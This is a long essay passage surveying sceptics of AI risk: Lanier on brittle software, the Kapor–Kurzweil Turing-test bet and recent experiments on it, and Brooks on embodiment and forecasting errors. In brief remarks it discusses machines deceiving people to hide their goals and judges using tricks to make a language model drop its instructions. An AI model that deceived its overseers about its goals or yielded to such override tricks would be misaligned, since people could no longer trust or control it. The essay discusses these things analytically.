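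Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is hard to refute because the next ball might be black however many harmless ones people have drawn, and "at some point" sets no deadline. The thought experiment shows that the safety of open research depends on facts about nature that nobody chose, but it doesn't show how likely the bad case is.

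Bostrom argues that civilisation would need constant worldwide surveillance and a much stronger form of global government to be safe against every technology of this kind. Gilder and Vigilante had used almost the same premise as a reason to reject relinquishment. Readers often take Bostrom to be recommending mass surveillance, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objected that he claims only that surveillance would be necessary given a sufficiently terrible invention. On this reading, the case for surveillance is only as strong as the probability that such an invention exists. Bostrom also lists smaller steps against particular dangers. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Such steps resemble Kurzweil's mixture of regulation and monitoring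 much more than Joy's general retreat from dangerous knowledge.

### Machines that organise among themselves

Brown and Duguid had stated a condition for changing one's mind, which was rare in this debate. They wrote in April 2000 that artificial life would remain a metaphor for society and no threat to it, at least until machines could do what people do in groups. Their examples included debates, choirs, committee meetings, unions, cartels and constitutional conventions. In the 2001 chapter they added designing a lab and reaching an agreement, and they inserted the words "among themselves". A chatbot that argues with a person has arguably entered a debate, but it would not meet the revised condition, which requires machines to organise with one another.

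They meant the list partly as a joke, but also to argue that people shape their future through institutions, and that machines that can't act together are just tools. *Generative Agents* (2023), by Park, O'Brien and colleagues, describes a well-known experiment that bears on whether machines can act together. The researchers filled a simulated town with twenty-five characters, each run by a language model, and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on invitations and several turned up at the right time, although the researchers had scripted neither.

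Software agents can make a simple arrangement among themselves and keep it. This arguably meets the simplest item on the list, reaching an agreement, and makes it harder to say that artificial agents have no social existence at all. But it is far less than a union or a constitution. The researchers supplied the idea of the party, the characters were imitating people in a small game world, and a party is no evidence that such agents would organise against anyone.

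The experiment does not weaken Brown and Duguid's argument about environments, because the characters lived in a world that the researchers had built and could switch off at any moment. Brown and Duguid relied on that kind of control. People have much less of it over agents on the open internet, where no single owner decides what the agents can reach.

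## Jaron Lanier's case that software does not improve like hardware, 2000

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000) accepted that computers would keep getting faster at a dizzying rate, but denied that the programs running on them were improving in the same way. His experience of software led him to conclude that powerful machines would not arrive. Bill Joy had much the same experience, having struggled for his whole career to make software reliable, but he concluded that such machines would go wrong.

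Edge published the essay in September 2000, and Wired ran it in December. *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), a blog post by the discussion group Emergent Epistemology Salon, gives Wired's subtitle as "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines". Lanier called the essay half a manifesto because the other half would have praised the computer culture he loved.

### The six beliefs

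Lanier's target was "cybernetic totalism", his name for the belief that people and reality are best understood as information processing. He broke it into six parts:

1. The deepest way to understand anything real is to treat it as a pattern of information.
2. People are patterns of this kind and nothing else.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or is an unimportant side effect.
4. Something like Darwin's theory is the best description of all creativity and culture.
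5. Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, will speed up the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and perhaps around 2020 computers will overwhelm everything else, including people.

Lanier's objections to the first and third beliefs are mostly philosophical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had told him in debate that experience is an illusion produced by the part of the brain that models the rest. Lanier answered that an illusion is itself an experience. He also imagined a "circle of empathy" that each person draws around whatever deserves rights and respect, and admitted that he left computers outside his own circle partly on faith. Like Searle's doubts about machine understanding, these objections do little to weaken the argument about superintelligence. Lanier seems to have recognized this,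 because he asked readers to judge his claims about real computers separately from his views on the first five beliefs.

He had practical objections to the second and fourth. An intelligence explosion needs a first program that can design its own successor, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could write one. He suspected that enthusiasts were hoping the software would develop by itself through Darwinian evolution. But he thought evolution was good at refining a design and bad at finding a different one, since it had produced feet, fins and claws but never a wheel. After more than a decade of work, researchers who bred programs by variation and selection had some impressive isolated results, but they had not made software in general better.

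Lanier named Kevin Kelly as one of the writers most entranced by this broadened Darwinism. Both men later became sceptics about superintelligence, but in 2000 Lanier was attacking the ideas about evolution and self-organisation that Kelly had celebrated in *Out of Control*.

### Fast chips, brittle programs

The engineering argument concerns the fifth belief. Like Joy, Lanier expected computers to become about a million times faster in thirty years. He didn't rule out that such a machine could do whatever a brain does, but he objected to the assumption that speed alone would make it do so.

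His main example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took an hour. By 2000 he had a laptop that was far faster in every respect, and the program had to run overnight. He gave several reasons for this:

- Work often grows faster than data. If a program has to compare every file with every other, 1,000 files require about 500,000 comparisons and 2,000 files require about two million. A chip that is twice as fast then takes twice as long over twice as many files.
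- The parts of a computer improve at different rates. Lanier's hard disk had grown faster than the connection to it, so the connection became a bottleneck.
- Software is "brittle", meaning that it breaks before it bends. One wrong character can stop a program, and large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to change, written for circumstances that no longer exist.
- Programmers in a hurry make things worse for whoever comes after them, and Moore's law itself keeps them in a hurry, because each new chip creates demand for a new version.

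Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved, but he saw no evidence that Moore's law was fast enough to overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

Lanier also considered whether one part of a system might change fast enough to transform the rest. For example, someone might run a neural network on top of Linux, an operating system with roots in the 1970s, and wait for the network to grow until it had an insight and rewrote the operating system. He replied that in every known example, the layers that change quickly can't change very much, just as germs quickly evolve resistance to a drug but would need a very long time to become owls.

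The argument then depends on whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because large programs are like that by nature. Lanier thought this was the most important question about the future of mankind if the runaway scenarios had any credibility at all. He supported the second answer only with an analogy to evolution, which, seen as a programmer of species, has always been slow too. Three years later he leaned towards the first answer. In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me*, Lanier (2003) suspected that the founders of computer science had got a few important starting points wrong. If so, somebody might correct them, and bad software would protect people only until then.

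Lanier compared software with living things again in a later essay, and Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, attacked the comparison in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006). Raymond wrote that changing a single letter of certain fruit-fly genes has drastic effects, so living things don't always tolerate small changes. He added that DNA and digital media both rely on error-correcting codes, which can fail. His example weakens the claim that software is uniquely brittle, but it doesn't show that large programs are any easier to improve.

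Lanier expected technology to cause plenty of trouble. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, looking after computers would eventually occupy almost everyone alive, on what he called "a planet of helpdesks". Inequality frightened him more. Bad software would keep genetic engineering expensive, so the very rich might buy near-immortality, and by the middle of the century they might hardly belong to the same species as everyone else. He thought bad software was also humanity's best protection against extinction, because it would make Joy's cheap biological weapons hard to produce.

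### Making people stupid so that machines look smart

Alan Turing had proposed that a computer deserves credit for thinking if a judge who exchanges messages with it and a person can't tell which is which. Lanier pointed out that this could happen either because the computer had become more like a person or because the person had become less intelligent.

Lanier thought people lowered themselves every day to make computers seem intelligent. He said Americans borrowed money they didn't need because borrowing improved their ratings in simple credit-rating programs, and everyone then treated the ratings as meaningful. Microsoft Word guessed what its users wanted to type, and nearly everyone he asked hated this. He concluded that artificial intelligence was better understood as a belief system than as a technology, and that people who held the belief put up with worse software.

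Lanier was right that a test with a human judge also measures the judge. There is less reason to suspect lowered standards when nobody's impression decides the outcome, as when a program wins at chess or finds a proof that another program can check. Lowered standards are also poor protection against machines, since people who overrate their machines will presumably fall sooner into the dependence that Kaczynski described. Lanier partly acknowledged this danger when he wrote that machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility are the same thing.

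### The Reality Club replies

The commenters on Edge included Kelly, Stewart Brand, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, Rodney Brooks, Dennett, the physicist Freeman Dyson and his son George, a historian of technology. Willard McCarty, a scholar of computing in the humanities, passed parts of the exchange on to a mailing list. His *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000) quotes George Dyson's reply at length. Dyson accepted that the world's code was lousy but drew the opposite conclusion from Lanier's. Early programmers had good code and unreliable hardware, and John von Neumann had worked out how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Dyson claimed that bad code on good hardware amounts to the same thing. He saw crashing Windows and forgotten subroutines as a primordial soup from which something like life would emerge, precisely because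 nobody had programmed it properly.

Dyson draws his equivalence too quickly. Suppose three copies of a part each fail once in a hundred times, and the machine uses the majority result. If the failures are independent, two or more copies fail together only about three times in ten thousand. But if all three run the same faulty program, they make the same mistake at the same time, and the vote does not catch it. Redundancy helps against bad code only when the copies have different faults. Living things differ from one another, which may be why Dyson found biology encouraging.

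Dennett complained that Lanier hadn't decided whether the totalists' dream was impossible or was dangerous because they might succeed. He offered Lanier a coherent middle position, that the totalists are wrong but will create something else that is evil if people take them seriously. He also warned Lanier that the essay would attract admirers who understood nothing about technology, as Joseph Weizenbaum's criticism of computers had in 1976.

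Dennett could be much ruder. In a post to the Extropians' mailing list, Jacques Du Pasquier quoted his advice to "Grow up and do some real criticism". According to the same post, Dennett also called it a foolish fantasy to expect that cell repair would soon make people physically immortal. Lanier had wondered in the essay whether Dennett accepted the sixth belief along with the others, and Dennett rejected at least this part of it.

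Brooks called Lanier "a closet Searlean", meaning that Lanier had quietly assumed, like John Searle, that a computer can't have a mind. According to Kurzweil's *Review of Flesh and Machines*, Brooks later argued in that book that even if Lanier's premise is true, it doesn't follow that artificial intelligence rests on an "intellectual mistake". Lanier's evidence does support the narrower claim that the field had oversold its products.

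Reviewing the essay in The American Prospect, Harvey Blume thought that the respondents had missed Lanier's main objection, which was to any theory that claims to explain everything. They had argued with him about practical matters instead. Their focus may have neglected the philosophical question, but the practical matters determine whether machine intelligence will grow out of control.

Transhumanists outside the circle also disagreed about the essay. In *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, an editor at the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, summed up Lanier's case as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded." Anders Sandberg, writing to the Extropians' mailing list, was less offended. He agreed that there was a lot of badly thought-out fluff about the coming transformation and admitted he had produced some himself.

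### Kurzweil's rebuttal

Lanier and Ray Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta that autumn. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier accused Kurzweil of choosing data points to fit his curves. He argued that a pessimist could do the same with space travel, starting with Sputnik and Apollo and ending with the latest failed missions to Mars. He added that dinosaurs had also grown larger and larger, and that a dinosaur who reasoned like Kurzweil would have predicted descendants as big as the universe.

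In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computing always helps. He said that each technology levels off, but the pressure to replace it then grows. Engineers turned to transistors, for example, when they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. He thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the shortsightedness of someone absorbed in today's difficulties. His example was the biochemists who in 1985 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and scoffed at a plan to finish it in fifteen years, although doubling the output every year would finish it in fourteen.

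He reported that in 1985 a $5,000 speech recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and couldn't process continuous speech, while by 2001 a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could process continuous speech. He also said that three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. From this he estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years.

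In the speech example, the newer program also ran on much faster chips, so better software accounts for only part of the improvement. The six-year figure is one entrepreneur's estimate from his own teams, and even if it is right, it supports much of what Lanier said. Kurzweil thought that the price-performance of processors was doubling about every year. At those rates, over thirty years, it would grow roughly a billion times and programmers' productivity only thirty-two times.

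Kurzweil therefore needed a way to get intelligence without writing most of it by hand. In his own field, pattern recognition, programmers used neural networks and other "self-organizing" methods that adjust themselves to examples. Such systems could become complex without the brittleness of explicit rules and behave in ways their designers hadn't predicted. He argued that the brain works the same way, starting with a fairly simple process set by the genome and filling in the rest from experience. By his estimate, the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while the brain's connections hold a million times more than the genome.

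Kurzweil expected to learn the brain's methods by studying it region by region, and he corrected Lanier's dates. He predicted that a thousand dollars would buy hardware equal to a brain by 2020, but that the software would take until about 2030 and machine intelligence would come to dominate only around 2040 or 2050. The year 2020 passed uneventfully, which counts against the belief as Lanier stated it, but not against Kurzweil's forecast.

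### What learning changed

Kurzweil's bet on learning systems turned out well. Today's language models get their abilities from training on a vast body of text. Lanier had treated writing the intelligence by hand and waiting for it to evolve as the only two options. Reverse engineering the brain, which Kurzweil considered a critical source of knowledge, contributed much less than he had hoped.

Machine learning also refuted Lanier's argument about layers. The neural networks did grow huge, but they run mostly on Linux and didn't require anyone to rewrite it. They form a fast-changing layer that has gone from sorting images to holding conversations and writing programs, while the old operating system beneath it has stayed recognisably the same. Some of the credit may belong to the hardware. According to the writer Andrew Smith, George Dyson later argued that programmers first adopted rigid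 methods to compensate for unreliable machines, and that dependable chips have since allowed looser, probabilistic ones.

Lanier could fairly reply that he had allowed for unforeseen intellectual achievements and that deep learning is one. But such an achievement could come at any time, so on that reading his essay predicts much less than its tone suggests.

Researchers now try to measure progress in this sort of software by estimating how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to the same level of ability. In December 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the gain at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Kurzweil's six-year doubling comes to 12 per cent a year, although he was measuring the work of programmers, not training efficiency. Epoch's central estimate strongly contradicts the idea that software stands still while hardware improves rapidly, but the range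 is too wide to settle the matter. Three years of progress would cut the computation needed by a factor of 216 at the central rate, by 125,000 at the top of the range, and not at all at the bottom.

None of these figures measures reliability, and Lanier's claims about that have held up better. He wrote that it was essentially impossible to make computers do complex tasks reliably, without crashes or security breaches, and that this could only be approximated at great expense. A language model tolerates errors that would have broken older software, and can usually make sense of a misspelled request. But it can also give a false answer as confidently as a true one, and engineers can't fix this by correcting a line of code. The programs it writes have the usual bugs and security holes, and somebody still has to test them.

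This unreliability probably doesn't protect anyone. A machine trying to improve its own software could write a hundred faulty versions and keep the one that passes its tests, much as von Neumann got reliable results from unreliable parts. Lanier jokes in his essay that a Windows crash will save humanity, leaving the conquering robots begging for someone to reboot them. The joke depends on machines failing by stopping, but learned systems often fail by continuing to run and doing the wrong thing, which is closer to what Joy feared.

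## Mitch Kapor's bet against a machine passing the Turing test, 2002

Mitch Kapor's doubts about machine intelligence are easier to check than Lanier's, because he bet money on them and set a date. In 2002 Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. It was the first wager on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for public predictions. Wired publicised the site and its early bets in its May 2002 issue. According to *Bet 1* (2002), the wager's page, the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Kapor co-founded, if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

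Alan Turing left most details of his test open, including how long the conversation should last and who should judge it. He predicted how well machines would do in five-minute conversations by about the year 2000, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not his standard for passing. Kapor and Kurzweil therefore needed more exact rules for their bet.

### The rules

Kurzweil (2002) published the terms that April in *A wager on the Turing test*. A three-person committee runs the test: Kurzweil or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third person those two choose. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. In each trial, every judge interviews all four candidates by text chat for two hours each, for a total of twenty-four hours. Candidates may invent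 their life stories. Judges and foils may not use machine intelligence to help them.

The machine passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three foils.

Suppose one judge identifies the machine and ranks it last, while the other two each rank it 3. Its median rank is 3, so it passes if at least two of the foils have medians of 3 or lower.

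The ranking is harder to pass than the vote. Suppose each judge votes "machine" only against the candidate he ranked last. If a machine fails the vote, at least two judges ranked it last, so its median rank is 1. No foil can have a median that low, so the machine also fails the ranking. A machine that passes the vote can still fail the ranking.

Luck also matters a good deal with only three judges. If the machine were a perfect imitation and the judges ranked the candidates at random, it would have at least an even chance of passing a trial, but it could easily fail. A session consists of at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the machine has to pass. At exactly even odds, it would have an 88 per cent chance of passing at least one of three trials and a 12 per cent chance of passing all three. The committee would have to decide how many passes to require before the test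 began.

The rules also let Kurzweil call a session before 2029 with a machine of his choice, if he raises the money for it. If that machine fails, the bet continues, but the Long Now Foundation can refuse to run more than two early sessions. Kapor wins only if the machines fail every session through the end of 2029.

### What books leave out

Kapor explained his side of the bet in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show Jeopardy, since both depend on recalling facts. (An IBM system did win Jeopardy in 2011.) But the Turing test allows questions about anything in human experience, real or imagined, and he thought that range was too broad for anyone to foresee when, or whether, a machine would pass.

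Kapor thought a clever judge could expose a computer by asking about human experiences, which it couldn't have without a body, sense organs, feelings or awareness. He argued that people's bodies shape their lives in countless ways, and that perceiving their surroundings and acting on them is as important to experience as thinking. He thought emotion was at least as basic as cognition and limited what a person can think. He also argued that people are conscious and can reflect on themselves.

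He then argued that a machine couldn't make up for this by reading. Kurzweil expected machines to acquire much of their knowledge from scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience and that most of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can't put it into words, so a machine wouldn't find it in books. He argued that a machine that had read everything would resemble a savant with gaping holes in his understanding, which a judge would notice.

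The field's record also made Kapor suspicious. Artificial intelligence researchers had promised in the 1980s that "expert systems", programs built from rules supplied by human specialists, would match those specialists in many areas. Investors funded start-ups on the strength of these promises, and the companies failed. He thought the idea that the brain is a computer would go out of date, as earlier comparisons with telephone switchboards had. Like Lanier, he thought computers look smarter to people who underestimate human beings.

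Kurzweil answered that a machine could learn about human life from text and from simulated bodies and environments. The rules of the bet help his case because they let both the machine and the human foils claim experiences they haven't had.

Another problem with the argument about tacit knowledge is that the foils can only type. If they can't put a piece of knowledge into words, it won't help them convince anyone. Kapor could reply that knowledge people can't state still affects what they say. A climber who can't explain how she keeps her balance might still describe a fall differently from someone who has only read about falling. Researchers have begun to test whether judges can notice that difference.

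### From five minutes to an hour

For a long time, claims that a machine had passed the test were weak. In June 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after fooling a third of its judges in five-minute chats. Kurzweil would have gained from accepting the claim, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

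Two cognitive scientists reported the first convincing pass in 2025 and added a longer test before formal publication. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then say which was the human. A judge who guessed would be right half the time. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games.

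Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73 per cent of its games. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 won 56 per cent. Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the researchers gave the models only some background on the game and told them to convince the judge that they were human, the figures fell to 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent, which suggests that judges weren't guessing. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, judges had identified the machine more than nine times in ten.

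Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, so even with triple the time, the judges could not reliably identify the machine. But a judge in Kapor's bet spends eight hours on a trial, thirty-two times as long. The bet's committee can also choose judges who are good at spotting machines, while Jones and Bergen used ordinary people with no special incentive to win.

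Their analysis of what judges asked weakens Kapor's case. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for making a language model drop its instructions. But these approaches were rare, and the judges who tried them may have been better at telling machines from people anyway.

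A Finnish experiment in May 2026 came closer to the length of the test in the bet. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected judges to catch the machine, because there is much less Finnish than English to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They let the model, GPT-5.2, write its own instructions for playing a human, adding only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. After 36 games, 17 judges had identified the human, 16 had mistaken the machine for the human and 3 were undecided.

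This result is weaker than it sounds. Segersven and Henttonen counted the machine as passing if judges did not do significantly better than chance, which is an easy standard to meet in a small experiment. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.03. But with so few games, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.36, so the judges may have had some real ability. They asked only about five questions each and had to answer someone else's questions on the same screen. A two-hour interview with one candidate could contain dozens of exchanges, giving a judge far more chances to catch a contradiction.

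The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on language. They took slang and missing commas as signs of a human, but the machine used both. They did slightly better than chance when they went by memories, feelings and tastes, which gives Kapor a little support. When they looked for signs of a body and senses, which he would have expected to work best, they were right exactly half the time, though that result is weak evidence because it comes from only 14 questions.

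The best evidence for Kapor's side comes from *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), an experiment with rock climbers. The language model could reproduce the facts and slang of climbing but couldn't write convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Perhaps experience leaves traces in what people write that only someone with the same experience can notice. The committee could therefore choose a climber as a judge, but it would also need a human foil who climbs.

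Software can also find traces that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues, one between two people and one between a person and a machine. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked the human dialogue 78 per cent of the time. The bet bars judges from using this kind of software. It also excludes speech, where machines are still easier to catch; human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right about 73 per cent of the time.

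### Where the bet stands

None of these experiments settles the wager. They were shorter than the rules demand, compared the machine with one person at a time instead of three, and had no committee member representing Kapor. The bet remains open until the end of 2029, but Kurzweil now looks more likely to win. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have put his chances at 85 per cent in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question about this bet. Talking plausibly about human life, the difficulty Kapor stressed most, no longer seems to be the main obstacle. A machine would still have to stay consistent for two hours and withstand a judge who is trying to make it fail.

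Kurzweil has kept to his date. At a San Francisco conference in April 2026, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to Lee's South Korean newspaper article *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (2026). He admitted that the definition of AGI may be vague. In September, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Kapor and Kurzweil specified both in their 2002 bet, and Kapor ended his essay by saying that he looked forward to comparing notes in 2029.

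### Passing for human and displacing humans

Kurzweil claimed that passing the test would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The experiments make this hard to accept. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with a persona as without one, although its abilities were the same. Ignorance was also one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine that knows more than people has to hide that knowledge to pass. Bergen told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

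A machine could be dangerous without being humanlike. Moravec's robotic companies displace people by outbidding them for energy and land, and Bostrom's machine displaces them by turning everything into a calculator. Either could fail a two-hour conversation about childhood memories, so nobody should feel much safer if Kapor wins because the best machine of 2029 gets Finnish slang wrong. Passing the test would show that a machine can imitate an ordinary person, which doesn't require the ability to take over the world.

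A pass would still be relevant to one part of the risk, deception. Jones described the test to Dolan as "a game about lying", and a machine that could deceive a suspicious expert for two hours would have a skill it would need to hide its goals. Fraudsters could use that skill much sooner. But contestants lie in this game because the rules require it, so a pass would not show whether a machine would choose to deceive its owners.

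Losing would also weaken Kapor's broader argument. He gave machines' lack of bodies and feelings as one reason to doubt that anyone could build a human-level machine at all. If a machine passed the test, it would show that a machine can learn to talk about human life without experiencing it. The roboticists' version of the argument, which is about acting in the physical world, would remain open because a text chat can't test physical tasks such as picking up a cup.

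## Rodney Brooks on bodies, competence and slow deployment

Rodney Brooks is the roboticist among these sceptics. He ran MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and founded companies that put robot vacuum cleaners into homes and robot arms into factories. Mitch Kapor bet that a machine without a body couldn't talk convincingly about human life, but Brooks has been more concerned with what machines can do in a kitchen or on a street, and with how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a working product.

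### Robots without a map

A typical robot of the early 1980s looked at its surroundings, built a model of them, worked out a plan and then moved. The computing was slow, and if someone shifted a chair while it was going on, the plan was wrong. Insects made Brooks doubt this procedure. He recalled in *Rodney Brooks*, an MIT Technology Review profile, that some insects have as few as 100,000 neurons and can't do the mathematics he was demanding of his robots. Yet they hunt, mate and dodge when he tries to slap them.

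Brooks replaced the central model with layers of simple behaviour, a design he called subsumption architecture. The bottom layer might only steer the robot away from nearby objects. The layer above it makes the robot wander, and another sends it towards places it hasn't visited. All the layers run at once, each connecting sensors to motors. A higher layer can briefly override a lower one, but if the higher layer fails, the robot still avoids obstacles. It has no map of the room and no central controller. Pransky (2015), in *The Pransky interview*, lists the walking robot Genghis among the first machines built this way and traces the same approach into the products of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

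Kevin Kelly had been looking for work like this, and in *Out of Control* he presented Brooks's robots as proof that useful behaviour can come from below. His rules about growing by chunking and controlling from the bottom up describe Genghis well. The book's title also shares a phrase with "Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control", a 1989 paper by Brooks and Anita Flynn that proposed exploring the planets with small rovers instead of large ones. Brooks was at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in July 1997 when a small rover of this kind rolled onto the surface of Mars.

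Brooks's robots also supported his view of minds. In the 1991 paper *Intelligence without Reason*, he argued that biological intelligence is organised quite differently from the way traditional artificial intelligence assumed. If competence has to be built up from perception and movement, a machine that can't yet match an insect is very far from outthinking people. But nobody has reached human-level intelligence by adding layers to an insect-like robot. The systems that later came closest to it in conversation learned from text, without first learning to perceive and move like an insect.

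### A tool and not a threat

Brooks applied this experience to superintelligence in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published a few months after Bostrom's book. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent machines "anytime in the next few hundred years". He also joined Edge's discussion of superintelligence that year.

Brooks's main complaint was that people had confused progress in one part of intelligence with progress in all of it. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, let a machine detect whether a picture showed a cat, but gave it no goals and no understanding of what a cat is or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. Brooks thought the Roomba was perhaps the most independent robot in the world at the time, yet it didn't distinguish a person from any other obstacle and had no concept of houses.

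Brooks didn't expect faster chips to fix this. People flew winged aircraft for over a century before researchers could make one land on a branch like a bird, and they managed it mainly by understanding the equations of stalling wings. He thought that to succeed, a malevolent machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could handle objects better than people can, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. He thought each of these was much harder than landing on a branch, and that achieving all of them would most likely take centuries.

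The list describes what a malicious machine would need, but Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi has no malice. A machine with access to money and networks could also pay people to do physical work for it. Understanding humans well enough to outwit them is a real obstacle, but language models have made more progress on it than on the others.

Brooks also cited in support a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and found that experts did no better than anyone else. Both groups tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. In the LessWrong thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, someone asked whether this was a fair summary and got the reply "Yeah". A comment there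 called Brooks perhaps a little glib but agreed with most of what he wrote.

If experts' dates are guesses, Brooks's "centuries" is a guess too. He also wrote that with spectacular luck machines would have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and he had no better method for that figure than the forecasters he criticised.

In 2014 Brooks listed the "symbol grounding problem", the difficulty of connecting a machine's symbols to things in the world, among the obstacles on which researchers had made little progress in decades. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he conceded that large language models had become fluent and could answer general questions without any of the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need. He included himself among the researchers who were stunned by this.

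### Seven errors of forecasting

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), Brooks blamed seven habits of thought for the fear of mass unemployment and the fear of machines that might try to destroy humanity. MIT Technology Review printed an adapted version that October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

The essay begins with the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978, nearly cancelled the programme several times and first used it for its intended purpose in 1991. GPS now helps synchronise the American electrical grid, and Brooks uses it to see which side of the street he is running on. He thought people were also overestimating AI in 2017 and probably underestimating its long-term prospects.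 This position is more moderate than his 2014 post suggests, since he allows that machines could become as capable as anyone fears and disputes only the date.

Brooks also criticized people for treating future technology as magic. Isaac Newton couldn't have explained an iPhone, so he couldn't have guessed its limits either. He might have supposed that it could run forever without charging, or turn lead into gold. Brooks said people make the same mistake when they answer his objections by saying he doesn't understand how powerful artificial general intelligence will be. This is a fair complaint against anyone who makes the imagined machine stronger each time someone finds a problem with it. But the argument for risk doesn't depend on unlimited power, since a chess program has many limits and still beats every human player.

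Brooks's most useful warning is that people judge a program as they would judge a person, inferring general competence from a single performance. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can surely also say whether a three-month-old could join in, or whether anyone can eat a Frisbee. In 2017, a program that labelled the photograph correctly could answer neither question.

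Brooks's warning still applies, although current models can label the photograph and answer the questions in his example. When he first tried ChatGPT, he wanted help moving a compiler to Apple's new chips, and it gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that didn't exist. A human programmer with that much knowledge of the subject would rarely invent functions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks explained that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer, and said the main work now is constraining these models with other software. He granted that coding assistants had made real progress within a year or so, though he called the field narrow. According to *The Myth Buster*, an account of an interview published by his current company, Robust AI, he also worries that the rush towards language models is drawing researchers away from other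 promising ideas.

The warning also applies to failures. Inventing a library function does not show that a machine is generally incompetent, just as producing a correct label does not show that it is generally competent. When a machine's abilities are this uneven, its successes can surprise people as well as its failures.

A closely related mistake is the misuse of what Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called suitcase words, which carry many meanings. "Learning" can mean mastering chopsticks, memorising a tune or finding one's way around a city, and people who hear that a machine has learned something tend to imagine the human version. Brooks wrote that the programs that beat the champions at chess and Go had no idea they were playing a game. That may be so, but they didn't need to know it to win. He also wrote that each new domain needed its own purpose-built learning system, which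 was accurate in 2017 but is much less so now that one model can translate, write programs and discuss Frisbees.

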